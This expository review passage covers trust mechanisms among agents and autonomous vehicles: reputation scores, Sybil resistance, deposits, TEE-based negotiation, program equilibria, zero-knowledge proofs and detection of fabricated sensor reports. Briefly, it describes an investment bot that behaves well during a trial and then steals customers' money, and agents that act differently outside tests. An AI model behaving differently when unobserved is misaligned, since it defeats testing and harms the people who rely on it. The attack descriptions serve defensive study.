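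Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does appreciably better than dues. If everyone instead welcomed newcomers and stopped cooperating once anybody cheated, the group would cooperate fully in a world without mistakes, but a single slip or malicious player would end cooperation for everyone. Starting newcomers on low-stakes dealings is also less efficient than dues, because the established players do not receive what the newcomers give up. People had found versions of the dues system for themselves. Sellers on eBay might wait for a new buyer's check to clear, and people who traded game cards by post expected the partner without a reputation to send a card first.

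An entry fee is a more direct way to make names expensive. It works well if everyone values money and membership about equally, which they usually don't. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, players stay for ten rounds on average, and a fee hurts a wealthy player only a hundredth as much as a poor one. A player gains 1 by cheating a cooperator, so the fee has to hurt a wealthy player by at least 1 to deter cheating. The same fee would hurt a poor player by at least 100, who can expect to earn only about 10. Similarly, a fee large enough to deter a robotaxi company from cheating would keep private car owners out.

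A deposit is fairer than a fee to honest participants because they get it back. It has to exceed the gain from cheating divided by the chance of getting caught. If a supplier could gain £10,000 from a fraud that buyers discover half the time, the deposit must be more than £20,000. Unlike a fee, a deposit requires an authority that both sides trust to decide who cheated. An operator must also be unable to spread one deposit over many names, because if it split £20,000 over ten names and cheated under one, it would risk only £2,000. Chitra, Penna and Schneider, in *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, study systems in which one deposit backs promises to several services. They prove that no rule for confiscating deposits can deter both an operator that keeps its other names out of an attack and one that attacks with several names together.

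### Ratings from other parties

B can also ask others about A, but then it has to decide whose ratings to believe. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, tackled this problem for file-sharing networks, where some users uploaded fake files. In EigenTrust, each party subtracts its bad dealings with every other party from its good ones, replaces negative results with zero, and scales the ratings it gives so that they add up to 1. This prevents anyone from handing out unlimited praise. A party's score is then the sum of the ratings it receives, each weighted by the rater's own score:

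t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

Here t is the list of scores, C is the table of ratings, and Cᵀ is C with its rows and columns swapped, so that multiplying by it adds up the ratings each party receives. The list p contains a few parties that everyone trusts from the start, and a is the share of trust that always goes to them.

Take three operators, X, Y and Z, with X trusted from the start and a set to 0.2. X has received useful reports only from Y, so it gives Y a rating of 1. Y has received six from X and two from Z, so it gives them 0.75 and 0.25. Z has received reports only from X and gives X a rating of 1. The scores are then

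X = 0.8(0.75Y + Z) + 0.2
Y = 0.8X
Z = 0.8 × 0.25Y

which gives X 0.51, Y 0.41 and Z 0.08. Z gets some credit across the network because Y vouches for it and X vouches for Y.

Now suppose Z creates a fake operator, S, at no cost, and the two give each other ratings of 1. Z's score roughly doubles, from 0.08 to 0.17, and S gets 0.14. If a were zero, Z and S would eventually hold all the trust in the network, because none of the trust that reached them would flow back out.

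In simulations by Kamvar and colleagues, EigenTrust still reduced bad downloads when up to 70 percent of users belonged to a malicious group. The method fails if one of the initial trusted parties belongs to the group, so this protection depends on choosing them well. Because EigenTrust also replaces negative ratings with zero, Y rates Z no lower than a party it has never dealt with, even if Z cheats Y repeatedly.

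Honest parties may also give inaccurate ratings. Friedman and Resnick mention that eBay users hesitated to leave negative feedback because they feared getting it in return. Loiseau's slides describe *peer prediction*, which pays raters according to how well their ratings predict someone else's. In the example, a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality. A high-quality product gives a buyer a good experience 85 percent of the time, and a low-quality one 45 percent. A buyer should expect a 71 percent chance that another buyer will report "good" after having a good experience, and a 54 percent chance after a bad one. The scheme converts each rating into the corresponding forecast and scores that forecast against the other buyer's report, so honesty is the best choice if the other buyer is honest. But always reporting "good" is also an equilibrium. Loiseau calls it less likely,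 but in this example it pays both raters more than honesty does, and someone who controlled both could easily arrange it.

### Why some scores resist fake identities

Z's trick with S is a small *Sybil attack*, in which one party poses as many. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) summarizes two basic results about such attacks. Douceur showed that, under realistic assumptions, preventing them requires a central authority that vouches for identities. Cheng and Friedman later proved that no *symmetric* reputation score can resist them, but that some asymmetric ones can.

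A score is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of ratings, not on the parties' names. An attacker can exploit this by copying the whole pattern, with a fake party for every real one and a fake rating for every real rating. The two halves of the network are then identical, so the copy of the best-rated party must score as highly as the original. According to Loiseau's slides, no symmetric score can fully protect its ranking even from an attacker who adds just one fake identity.

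To resist Sybils, a score has to treat somebody as special, and the natural choice is the party that is asking. Suppose a buyer's agent has paid a supplier, P, £100 in the past. An attacker runs another supplier, Q, and has created 1,000 fake customers that have paid Q millions. If each past payment is a pipe as wide as the amount paid, Q's score can be the *maximum flow*, the most that could run from the buyer to Q through all the pipes. The attacker can make the pipes between Q and its fake customers as wide as it likes, because it keeps the money. But the flow can reach those customers only through the payments they made to P. If these total £30, Q scores at most 30, and another thousand fake customers won't raise that limit unless they also spend real money at P.

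Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, prove a limit of this kind for payments between software agents, if the attacker controls none of the suppliers the buyer already uses. The limit applies to each name separately, so Q could pass its flow on to ten new names and each could score 30. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, point out that an attacker's total gain can therefore grow without limit as it adds names. A buyer can prevent this by treating the flow as a budget. Each purchase uses up part of the budget until the goods arrive, so the ten names share a total of 30.

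Maximum flow also doesn't fully protect the ranking. Suppose the buyer's pipe to Q has a width of 5, its pipe to an honest rival, R, has a width of 1, and a pipe from Q to R has a width of 5. R scores 6 and Q scores 5. Q now splits into two names, one that keeps the pipe from the buyer and one that keeps the pipe to R. R no longer receives flow through Q, so its score falls to 1, and Q ranks first with its score still at 5. This example contradicts Stannat and colleagues, who describe maximum flow as safe from attacks on rank as well. Loiseau's slides correctly describe it as vulnerable to them.

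Any score of this kind gives honest newcomers zero, the same as a fake identity that has spent nothing, because nobody the buyer knows has dealt with them. They have to earn their first link by offering a discount, paying a deposit or finding someone to vouch for them, which is another form of dues.

### A good record spent on one fraud

A party can also behave well for years and then use its reputation to commit a single large fraud. The beta score is poorly suited to stopping this because a lie lowers it less when the record is longer. After 98 good reports, one lie lowers a car's score from 0.99 to 0.98. After eight good reports, the same lie lowers it from 0.90 to 0.82.

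People may also check a trusted party less often. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect in a model of a marketplace where sellers lose reputation when customers complain. If deceived customers complain less about highly rated sellers, a fixed penalty per complaint deters those sellers least, so the paper increases the penalty with the seller's reputation. In its simulated market of language-model sellers, the settings used make the penalty for a complaint that counts 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none. The paper assumes how quickly scrutiny falls rather than measuring it, so the direction of the adjustment is more reliable than its size.

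Comparing what is at stake now with what was at stake before also helps. Post, Shah and Mislove designed Bazaar, a reputation system for online marketplaces that calculates maximum flow over past successful sales. As Ramji and colleagues describe it, Bazaar treats a purchase as safe only if the flow between buyer and seller exceeds the price. Suppose a supplier has honestly filled fifty £100 orders for a buyer, and the two have no other links. That record supports a purchase under £5,000, but not one of £100,000.

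None of this deters a party that is about to leave and no longer needs its name. A deposit does deter it if the authority holds the money until customers have had time to complain. Friedman and Resnick also mention a model in which a departing party can sell its name, which gives it a reason to protect the name's reputation until then. The drawback is that the buyer gets a reputation it didn't earn.

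### Judging a car without tracking it

If a car always broadcasts under the same name, anyone with a few roadside receivers can follow it home. Frequent name changes prevent this, but they also erase the car's record, so an honest car's score keeps returning to 0.50 and a dishonest car gets a fresh start. Moving the record to the new name would make the car trackable again, because a record of exactly 412 good reports and 3 bad ones would be easy to recognize.

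Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that accountability online suffers mainly because people can throw identities away, and that anonymity itself does little harm. They propose gatherings at which each person who turns up gets one pseudonym. Friedman and Resnick suggest a similar "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, one per person in each community. An intermediary checks that a person has not had one before, then signs the new pseudonym without seeing it, as if signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The intermediary therefore doesn't know who holds which pseudonym, unless it can guess from the timing.

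These schemes suit an online forum, where others can link a pseudonym only to its owner's posts, but not a car, whose pseudonym they can also link to its location. Anyone who sees the same pseudonym leave the same driveway every morning can easily work out whose it is, even if the intermediary discloses nothing.

For fleets, an operator-level name removes much of the conflict. A can prove that it belongs to X without revealing which of X's 1,000 cars it is, and any lie goes on X's record. X also can't easily discard its name, since a new one would require new permits and a new brand, which work like a large entry fee. A software firm can set up a shell company much more cheaply, so a deposit is more important for its agents. The owner of a single car gets no privacy from an operator-level name, because it identifies that one car. Private cars could share a name with every other car that runs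 the same manufacturer's software, but an owner who tampered with that software would damage the reputation of all the others.

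## Theory: ways to disclose only under conditions

A long record or a large deposit gives a sender a reason to tell the truth, but neither stops the receiver from misusing what it learns. A supplier that has found a cheaper way to make a part faces this problem when it tries to sell the method to a buyer. The buyer's agent won't agree to a price without knowing what the method is. Once the agent knows, the buyer can use the method without paying.

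### Arrow's paradox

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, described a paradox in selling information. Buyers can't judge what information is worth until they have it, and by then they have no need to pay. Property rights would solve the problem, because the buyer would owe money for using the information. But Arrow doubted that any law could protect information fully, because using a method reveals part of it, employees take what they know to other firms, and it is hard to draw a line between similar ideas.

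A buyer could instead offer the average value of such methods without looking at the one on sale. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) explains why the market may then collapse. Suppose methods are worth 1, 2, 3 or 4, and a seller who keeps a method gets its full value. Buyers offer 2.5, so sellers whose methods are worth 3 or 4 withdraw. The average of the remaining methods is 1.5, so sellers whose methods are worth 2 also withdraw, and only the worst methods remain. An audited supplier could avoid this by showing its audit, but here the seller would have to reveal the method itself to prove its value.

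Firms usually sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) before such talks. An NDA helps only if the seller later notices misuse and can prove it in court, which is difficult when the method is used inside someone else's factory.

### A negotiation that erases itself

*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) models the paradox and proposes a way round it. An invention is worth *v* if seller and buyer develop it together, but the seller alone would get only a fraction *a* of that. The seller discloses a part worth *d*. The buyer would gain *d* − *P* by paying a price *P* for this part and *d* by taking it without paying, so it takes it. The seller is left with *a*(*v* − *d*) from the part it kept back. Each pound of value disclosed therefore costs the seller *a* pounds, so it does best to disclose nothing. If the invention is worth £100,000 and *a* is 0.4, the seller makes £40,000 alone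 and the two firms forgo the other £60,000.

The proposal is to hold the negotiation inside a trusted execution environment (TEE). The seller loads an agent that has the details of the invention, and the buyer loads an agent with a spending limit. The seller's agent shows the buyer's agent everything, they bargain over the price, and each then accepts or exits. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller. If either exits, or time runs out, the program deletes the session, including everything the buyer's agent received, so the buyer's staff never see the invention and cannot steal it.

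The price comes from Nash bargaining, a standard model in which the two sides choose the split that maximizes the product of their gains over having no deal. Without a deal, the seller has av and the buyer has 0. If the seller ends up with s, the product is (s − av)(v − s). The two brackets always add up to (1 − a)v, and a product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Each side therefore gains (1 − a)v/2, and the seller receives

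s = av + (1 − a)v/2 = (1 + a)v/2

In the example, the seller gets £70,000 and the buyer £30,000, so each is £30,000 better off than without the deal. Full disclosure is now the seller's best choice, because each pound of value it discloses brings in (1 + a)/2 pounds instead of a. These figures assume that the two split the gains equally, but a buyer with several inventors to choose from might well get more.

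The agents don't have to be perfect. In one of the paper's examples, inventions are worth anything up to 1, the seller's share is 60 percent, and the buyer's agent misses the right price by a random amount. The seller's agent rejects offers that are too low. Without a spending limit, the buyer stops gaining on average once the errors range up to 0.4 in either direction. Capping spending at 0.6, the price of the most valuable invention, lets the buyer tolerate errors of up to 0.6. But the example assumes that errors are as likely to be low as high, and a seller's agent that could talk the buyer's agent into overpaying might push it to the limit every time.

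Deletion can also benefit the party that forgets. Schlegel and Sun describe a shop that sells to the same customer on two days. The most the customer would pay is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1, and the shop doesn't know the amount. A shop with a memory raises its price after a sale, so the customer is less willing to buy on the first day. This shop does best by charging 0.30 on the first day, then 0.60 if the customer bought and 0.30 if not, which earns it 0.45 on average over the two days. A shop that provably forgets the customer charges 0.50 on both days and earns 0.50 on average.

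### How large a secret the hardware can protect

The deletion is only as reliable as the hardware. Stephenson and colleagues suggest dividing the secret among several hardware providers, so that any k of them could reconstruct it together but fewer than k would learn nothing. The secret is then safe if k providers would lose more than they gain by stealing it.

Let p be the chance of detecting any one provider's break-in, and C the penalty that each provider pays if the theft comes to light. If detections are independent and one is enough to expose the whole group, the theft stays hidden with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Each thief then gets v/k. The theft does not pay if

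(1 − p)ᵏ × v/k ≤ [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] × C

which rearranges to

v ≤ kC[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] / (1 − p)ᵏ

With three providers, a detection chance of 0.5 each and a penalty of 1, the theft stays hidden one time in eight. The condition becomes v/24 ≤ 7/8, so the largest safe secret is worth 21. The paper arrives at the same formula, but the inequality just before it mistakenly uses pᵏ, the chance of detecting all k break-ins, instead of the chance of detecting at least one. With that inequality, the limit would be 3/7.

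A detection chance of 0.5 is generous. Stephenson and colleagues use 0.005 in their own rough estimate, with any three of five providers able to rebuild the secret. They set the penalty at $7.5 billion per provider, their guess at the value of a provider's entire secure-computing business. They also assume that conspiracies attract extra attention, which raises the chance of exposure from 1.5 to 4.4 percent. This gives a limit of about $1 billion, compared with about $340 million without the extra attention. Everything that one theft would expose counts toward the limit, so thousands of small negotiations on the same hardware could together exceed it.

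### What attestation leaves open

Both firms rely on attestation, the hardware's signed statement of which program it is running, to know that the deletion will happen. A chip that is damaged or leaks secrets can still sign a valid statement. Schlegel and Sun list published attacks that work out a TEE's secrets from its cache timing, instructions the processor runs ahead of time, and memory access patterns. Someone with physical access to the machine has more ways to attack it, so Stephenson and colleagues recommend additional evidence that the machine is in a cloud provider's data centre.

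Attestation also identifies a program but does not show that the program is correct. If the deletion routine misses a log file, the hardware will still attest to the faulty version.

The TEE also does not make the seller honest. The NDAI model assumes that a seller can hold back part of an invention's value but cannot exaggerate it. A real seller's agent could bring fabricated test results into the TEE, and the hardware would protect them just as it protects real ones. Finally, the agents have to respond sensibly to the attestation. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) found that language models did so consistently only when the attestation failed.

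### Programs that depend on each other

Two operators can also make their promises conditional on each other. Suppose X and Y each decide whether to share hazard data. An operator that shares lowers its own payoff by 1, because it improves a rival's service, and raises the rival's payoff by 3. If both share, each gains 2. But each operator is better off by 1 if it withholds, whatever the other does, so in this *prisoner's dilemma* neither shares and both get 0.

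A legal contract is the everyday solution. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* points out that each party's commitment to honor a contract is conditional on the other's. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz applied this idea to games in which each player submits a program that reads the other's code before acting. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

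*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti et al., 2026) uses Tennenholtz's CliqueBot as its first example. CliqueBot cooperates if and only if the other program's code is identical to its own. If X and Y both submit it, both share and get 2. If only Y submits it, Y's program withholds and X gets at most 0. Tennenholtz proved more generally that programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. That includes the outcome in which nobody shares, so reading code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

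CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it is useless between real rivals, whose code is never identical. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that two such programs would refuse to cooperate just because one was written in C++ and the other in Python. A more robust program searches for a proof, up to a maximum length, that the other will share information with it, and shares only if it finds one.

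Two programs of this kind will both share if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each must first prove that the other will share. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic, which says that if a system can prove "if there is a proof of this claim, the claim is true", then it can prove the claim itself. Here the claim is that both programs share. If there is a short enough proof of it, both programs find the proof and share, which makes the claim true. The programs can prove this from the code alone, so by Löb's theorem the claim has a proof, and both share.

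Duclaux and colleagues also worked out what happens when this cautious program meets a trusting one, which shares unless it finds a proof that the other will withhold. Swapping "share" and "withhold" turns each program into the other, so one must share and the other must withhold. The cautious program never shares with one that withholds, so it must be the one withholding, while the trusting program shares and gets nothing back.

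*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that doesn't use proofs. With a small probability, say 5 percent, it shares unconditionally. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, each simulation starts another until one shares unconditionally, which takes 20 levels on average. Every level above then copies that decision. According to *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024), the method is easy to implement and works even with programs that are hard to interpret.

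### Telling a secret only to the right program

In the data-sharing example, each side already knows what the other wants and knows. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adds private information. Each party submits a device that inspects the other devices, then decides what to do and whom to tell the party's private information.

Suppose a buyer's firm would pay up to £100. With such a device, the firm's agent could reveal this figure only to a supplier's device that would reveal its own cost and set the price halfway between the two. If the cost is £60, the price is £80 and each side gains £20.

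The paper's example is two countries on the brink of war. One has a strong army and could prove it by admitting inspectors, which would win it a better settlement. But the inspectors would also discover the army's weak point, and the rival could then attack it. So the country keeps them out, and the war goes ahead. With conditional devices, the country could admit the inspectors only if the rival's device ruled out such an attack.

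DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that these devices can sustain an outcome in equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions:

- Some joint plan, which may involve a coin toss, produces the outcome.
- Each party, knowing only its own secret, expects at least as much as it would get if all the others punished it and kept their secrets from it.

An *efficient* outcome, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing, is possible if it meets both conditions. The halfway price meets them because the worst punishment is a refusal to trade, which leaves each side with 0. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed in 1983 that if the two sides could lie about their figures, they would sometimes miss a deal that benefits both.

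The result has demanding technical requirements. Parties must be able to prove their secrets but not fake them, and the devices must bind their owners and be open to inspection. DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a version in which the programs don't need identical code. Its programs, like Oesterheld's, sometimes cooperate unconditionally, which a cheater can exploit. If they do so with 1 percent probability at each step, cheating gains at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

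### When operators won't show their code

Driverless-car companies that guard their crash records are unlikely to show a rival their driving software. DiGiovanni and Clifton name two difficulties with showing code. Y has to know that the code X shows is the code X runs, and the code may reveal the secrets it is meant to protect. Attestation helps with the first difficulty. To address the second, X could keep its strategy and its private data in separate modules and show only the strategy. Or both sides could put copies of their agents in a secure box, where the copies read each other's code and report only the resulting decisions. If a copy tries to send out anything more, the box deletes its contents. The secure box resembles the NDAI arrangement and depends on similar security.

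Neither reply helps if nobody can tell from the code what an agent will do, which is the usual situation with neural networks. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each side can change what its program does without the other noticing, the only stable outcomes (leaving aside random strategies) are those that exist without any inspection. X and Y are then back to sharing nothing. Y could test X's program on 10,000 recorded situations, but X could still make it behave differently in any situation outside the test.

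Tests work better when a program cannot tell that it is being tested. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* (2024) gives the example of an investment bot that goes through a free trial before it receives a customer's money. If the bot remembers the trial, it can behave well until the trial ends and then steal the money, so the customer does not use it. If it cannot tell whether the trial has ended, it would risk being caught during the trial, so it has reason to behave well throughout, and both sides gain.

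*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses conditional commitments instead of code sharing. Each agent proposes an action, sees the other proposals, and decides whether to commit. The proposals become binding only if everyone commits. In the data-sharing example, X and Y both propose to share and both commit. X gains nothing by proposing to withhold, because Y then declines to commit, or by proposing to share without committing, because Y is then free to withhold too.

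In Zhu and colleagues' model, the environment enforces commitments automatically, whereas two operators would need a contract, a deposit or a program in a TEE to enforce them. The scheme also covers only actions, so it would stop X from breaking a promise to send hazard reports but not from sending false reports.

### Proving one fact and nothing else

Sometimes the other side needs only one fact. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose car A has to show that it never exceeded 50 km/h on a trip, but operator X wants to keep the route private.

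First, A seals each recorded speed using a *commitment scheme*, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2018) explains that the receiver cannot see what is inside and the sender cannot change it afterwards. Some schemes also let anyone add and subtract sealed numbers without opening them.

If A was driving at 43 km/h, the verifier subtracts the sealed speed from 50 and gets a sealed 7, without seeing the number. A must then show that this number is not negative. It seals six digits, each 0 or 1, with place values of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, which together make 7 (1 + 2 + 4). The verifier subtracts their sealed total from the sealed 7, and A opens the result to show that it is 0. If A had been driving at 58 km/h, the difference would have been −8, which no combination of these digits can produce.

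A could still cheat by sealing something other than a 0 or a 1 as one of the digits. To rule this out, A prepares two more envelopes for each digit, one containing 0 and the other 1, in random order. The verifier tosses a coin. On heads, A opens both envelopes to show a 0 and a 1. On tails, A picks the envelope that matches the digit and opens only the difference between it and the digit's own envelope, which must be 0. A false digit can pass one of these tests but not both, so it passes each round at most half the time. Its chance of passing 20 rounds with fresh envelopes is below one in a million. The verifier sees only zeros and shuffled pairs, not speeds or positions. Practical systems condense all this into one short proof.

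A proof like this works well when the verifier can state the question in advance. Stephenson and colleagues give two reasons why it works less well for selling an invention. First, the buyer may not know what to ask. For example, a firm that wants a forklift and gets proof that a product lifts 10,000 pounds on very little gasoline may discover that it has bought an elephant. Second, the proven fact can itself be valuable. During the Second World War, news that someone had achieved a controlled nuclear chain reaction would have steered rival programs away from dead ends.

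The speed proof also shows only that the numbers A sealed were no higher than 50. A could have made them up, so the speed sensor has to sign its readings as it takes them, and the verifier needs to know that they cover the whole trip. CCTI is developing both the proofs and attestations that tie data to its source.

A signed reading can still be wrong. Many cars calculate their speed from how fast the wheels turn. If someone fits tires with a circumference 10 percent larger than the sensor assumes, a car driving at 54 km/h records 49. With a limit of 50 km/h, the signature and the proof are both valid even though the car was speeding. Detecting the error requires a measurement independent of the car's sensor, such as a roadside radar reading.

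## Simulations and vehicle tests: catching a false report from a genuine vehicle

Few roads have a radar that could confirm a car's report, so the independent measurement usually has to come from another car. That second report can add a great deal, but it may add nothing if both reports could be wrong for the same reason.

### What a second report is worth

Suppose a hazard blocks the road in 1 of every 100 cases. Five percent of senders report "blocked" whatever they see, and the rest never make mistakes. If the road is blocked, car B always gets the warning. If it is clear, B gets one only from a liar. After one report, the chance that the road is blocked is therefore

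0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.17

This is just below the one in five that B needs to take the detour. Now a second car reports the same blockage. If the two senders are independent, a clear road produces both reports only when both senders are liars, and the chance becomes

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 0.05) = 0.80

The 80 percent figure assumes that the two reports come from separate parties. If every liar would send a second report under another name, that report adds no evidence, so the chance of a real hazard stays at 17 percent, and reports under a hundred more names would not change it. Even if only one liar in ten has a second name, two reports raise the chance to only 58 percent.

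Shared sensor errors have a similar effect without anybody lying. Suppose that on 2 percent of clear roads, a shadow looks like a fallen tree to every car with a particular camera system. After two matching reports from such cars, the probability of a hazard is 31 percent, and further reports from them can never raise it above 34 percent. Cars in one fleet are likely to share such flaws, so after one of operator X's cars has reported a hazard, B may learn more from one car belonging to a third operator than from ten more of X's cars.

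### Physics and the receiver's own sensors

Shahariar and Phillips (2025), in *A Survey of Security Threats and Trust Management*, describe trust models as a second line of defense, behind cryptography, against insiders such as car A. In nearly all the models they reviewed, each receiver does the checking. They found only one that checks the sender's trustworthiness before the message goes out, and it uses a roadside unit to settle disputes. Receivers in that model can act on a message immediately, which matters when they have only seconds to react.

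The simplest check a receiver can make is whether a message is physically possible. A car that reports a speed of 50 km/h cannot be 100 meters farther along the road one second later. This check catches faulty equipment and crude false reports, but an attacker who takes more care can send false figures that are physically possible.

B can also compare a message with its own sensor readings. Cheng, Yin and colleagues tested this in *A General Trust Framework for Multi-Agent Systems* (2021) by simulating platoons, which are lines of cars that follow a leader closely and coordinate by radio. Each car compared its neighbor's reported speed and distance with its own measurements, and counted abrupt changes in acceleration against the neighbor. With the default settings, the trust score is the same as the beta score. In platoons of ten cars with up to three attackers, the attackers' scores fell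 when they misbehaved, but more slowly if they had long good records. The study gives no detection or false-alarm rates for this test, and it assumes that the sensors are always accurate. More fundamentally, B can't check reports about things its sensors can't detect, which are the reports it needs most.

In the same study, a simulated junction controller reserved more space and time for cars with low trust scores instead of excluding them. Ten cars at a time crossed ten junctions, and between 20 and 100 percent of them were untrustworthy, meaning they might not keep to the path they had agreed. Cars collided 64 to 89 percent less often than with a small fixed reserve. They also collided 18 to 72 percent less often than with a controller that had learned how much room to leave but had no trust scores, so the scores themselves helped. Collisions stopped entirely only when the researchers no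 longer rewarded the controller for keeping traffic moving.

### When the majority is wrong

If B can't see the hazard, it can ask several cars and accept the majority's answer. Suppose five cars make independent errors. If each is wrong 20 percent of the time, the majority is wrong only 6 percent of the time. But if each is wrong 60 percent of the time, perhaps because a parked van hides a pedestrian from most of them, the majority is wrong 68 percent of the time.

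In *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, Saidi, Laimona and colleagues (2025) compared majority voting with a two-expert rule, under which a vehicle changes its judgment only if two vehicles with better views both contradict it. They tested both on computer-generated groups of 20 vehicles whose judgments were wrong 52.7 percent of the time. Majority voting corrected 8 percent and introduced errors in 50 percent, while the two-expert rule corrected 50.8 percent and introduced errors in 2 percent.

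These percentages can't all be shares of the same total. Only 47.3 percent of the judgments were right to begin with, so voting could not have changed 50 percent of all judgments from right to wrong. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, but it still depends on the error rates of the vehicles in the group. When every vehicle had an error rate of 22 percent or less, majority voting did better than the two-expert rule. When error rates were between 80 and 95 percent, every rule did more harm than good.

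The simulation also assumes that vehicles with better views make fewer errors. That is reasonable for vehicles that report what they detect, but the simulation doesn't include any that send deliberately false reports. Such a vehicle could falsely report that it has the best view of the crossing, so B would have to verify the sender's position before treating it as an expert.

### Trust scores that weigh what was at stake

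B may also give more weight to some senders than others. Minhas, Zhang and colleagues (2010), in *A Multi-faceted Approach to Modeling Agent Trust for Effective Communication*, proposed an early scheme for this that ranks senders by role, with police and other authorities first, then experts such as traffic reporters, then experienced local drivers, then everyone else. The receiver also keeps a score for each sender it has dealt with. It weights a report by the sender's role or score, whichever is higher, and gives less weight to reports that are old or come from far away.

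The researchers simulated 100 cars on a street map of north Boston, with up to 80 percent of them always sending false reports about congestion on one road. Adding five authority cars, which always sent true reports, raised the average speed of traffic at every percentage of cars sending false ones. Combining roles with experience worked better than using either alone. Average speed measures how much false reports disrupt traffic, but not how many cars the scheme wrongly distrusted when their reports were true.

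Another weakness of the scheme is that its formula for experience penalizes the most trusted senders least, although Minhas and colleagues intended trust to be easy to destroy. Scores run from −1 to 1, and when a sender with a score *T* of 0 or more lies, its score falls by a fixed fraction of 1 − *T*. If that fraction is one half, a newcomer at 0 drops to −0.5 after one lie, but a sender at 0.9 drops only to 0.85, and its score doesn't become negative until its sixth lie.

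A liar can exploit any scheme that treats all reports alike by reporting potholes truthfully and lying about a serious accident. Abasıkeleş-Turgut (2026), in *IPEK*, proposes a score that depends on how serious the event is and how critical its location is. A correct report closes part of the gap between the current score and 1, and a false one removes a share of the score itself. For a minor event in a minor place, a correct report closes 3 percent of the gap. For a serious event in a critical place, a false report can remove 67 percent of the score. A car at 0.80 that lies once about such an event therefore drops to

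0.80 × (1 − 0.668) = 0.265

and needs 43 correct reports about minor events to get back to 0.80, or nine about serious ones.

Cars that witness an event send their ratings of other cars to a central authority, which combines them and excludes cars whose trust stays low. Dishonest cars can corrupt these ratings too, by giving honest cars 0 and each other 1. IPEK therefore compares each car's ratings with the median of other witnesses' ratings, and gives less weight to cars whose ratings regularly differ from it.

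Abasıkeleş-Turgut simulated 150 cars on a two-by-two-kilometer grid of streets, with 40 places where hazards came and went. The attackers in the table reported minor events truthfully but reported serious ones as absent. In most rows, they also sent false ratings. The baseline for comparison is the beta score.

| Share of attackers | What they falsify | Attackers excluded, IPEK / beta | Honest cars excluded, IPEK / beta |
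|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Reports and ratings | 94% / 85% | 2% / 11% |
| 25% | Reports and ratings | 90% / 77% | 8% / 21% |
| 30% | Reports and ratings | 79% / 69% | 17% / 30% |
| 40% | Reports and ratings | 35% / 51% | 68% / 54% |
| 40% | Reports only | 96% / 86% | 1% / 8% |

When attackers falsify their ratings as well as their reports, IPEK fails once they make up about a third of all cars. Attackers are then often the majority of the witnesses rating a car, so they control the median, and the scheme penalizes honest cars for disagreeing with it. The beta score fails in the same range, though less abruptly. When attackers falsify only their reports, they do little damage to the scheme even at 40 percent of all cars.

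Attackers caused trouble sooner when they lied regardless of how serious an event was. Some alternated between lying for 20 seconds and behaving honestly for 20 seconds. When these attackers made up 30 percent of the cars and also sent false ratings, IPEK excluded 55 percent of them and 50 percent of the honest cars. The beta score excluded 94 percent of the attackers and 40 percent of the honest cars.

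Exclusion is also slow. With 25 percent of the attackers in the table, IPEK took about four minutes on average to exclude an attacker, measured from the attacker's first opportunity to lie. Exclusion therefore protects drivers who come later, but not a car that has to react to the first lie. The simulation also assumes that every car keeps one identity, which conflicts with changing names for privacy. The simulated attackers only hide real hazards, so the results do not show how well IPEK would catch car A, which invents one.

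### False objects in a shared picture

In *collaborative perception*, cars go beyond short warnings and exchange sensor data so that each can detect objects around corners and behind trucks. They may send raw laser scans, partly processed data, or a list of detected objects. False data can change what the receiving car perceives, and its driving software may react before any trust score has changed.

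In *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2023) tested false reports in groups of three to five simulated cars, each with one attacker. When the cars shared raw or partly processed data, the attacker made a nonexistent car appear, or a real one disappear, in at least 86 percent of cases. When they shared finished lists of detected objects, adding a false car worked 99 percent of the time, but removing a real one almost never worked, because an honest car's sighting stays in the combined list even if the attacker leaves that object out.

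The researchers also recorded sensor data from three real cars at MCity, a mock town for vehicle tests in Michigan, and replayed it with false data added. In one replay, the driving software stopped for a car that did not exist. In another, it failed to give way to a car that the attacker had hidden, and reported a collision. The false data was added only to the recordings, so no real car braked or crashed because of an attack.

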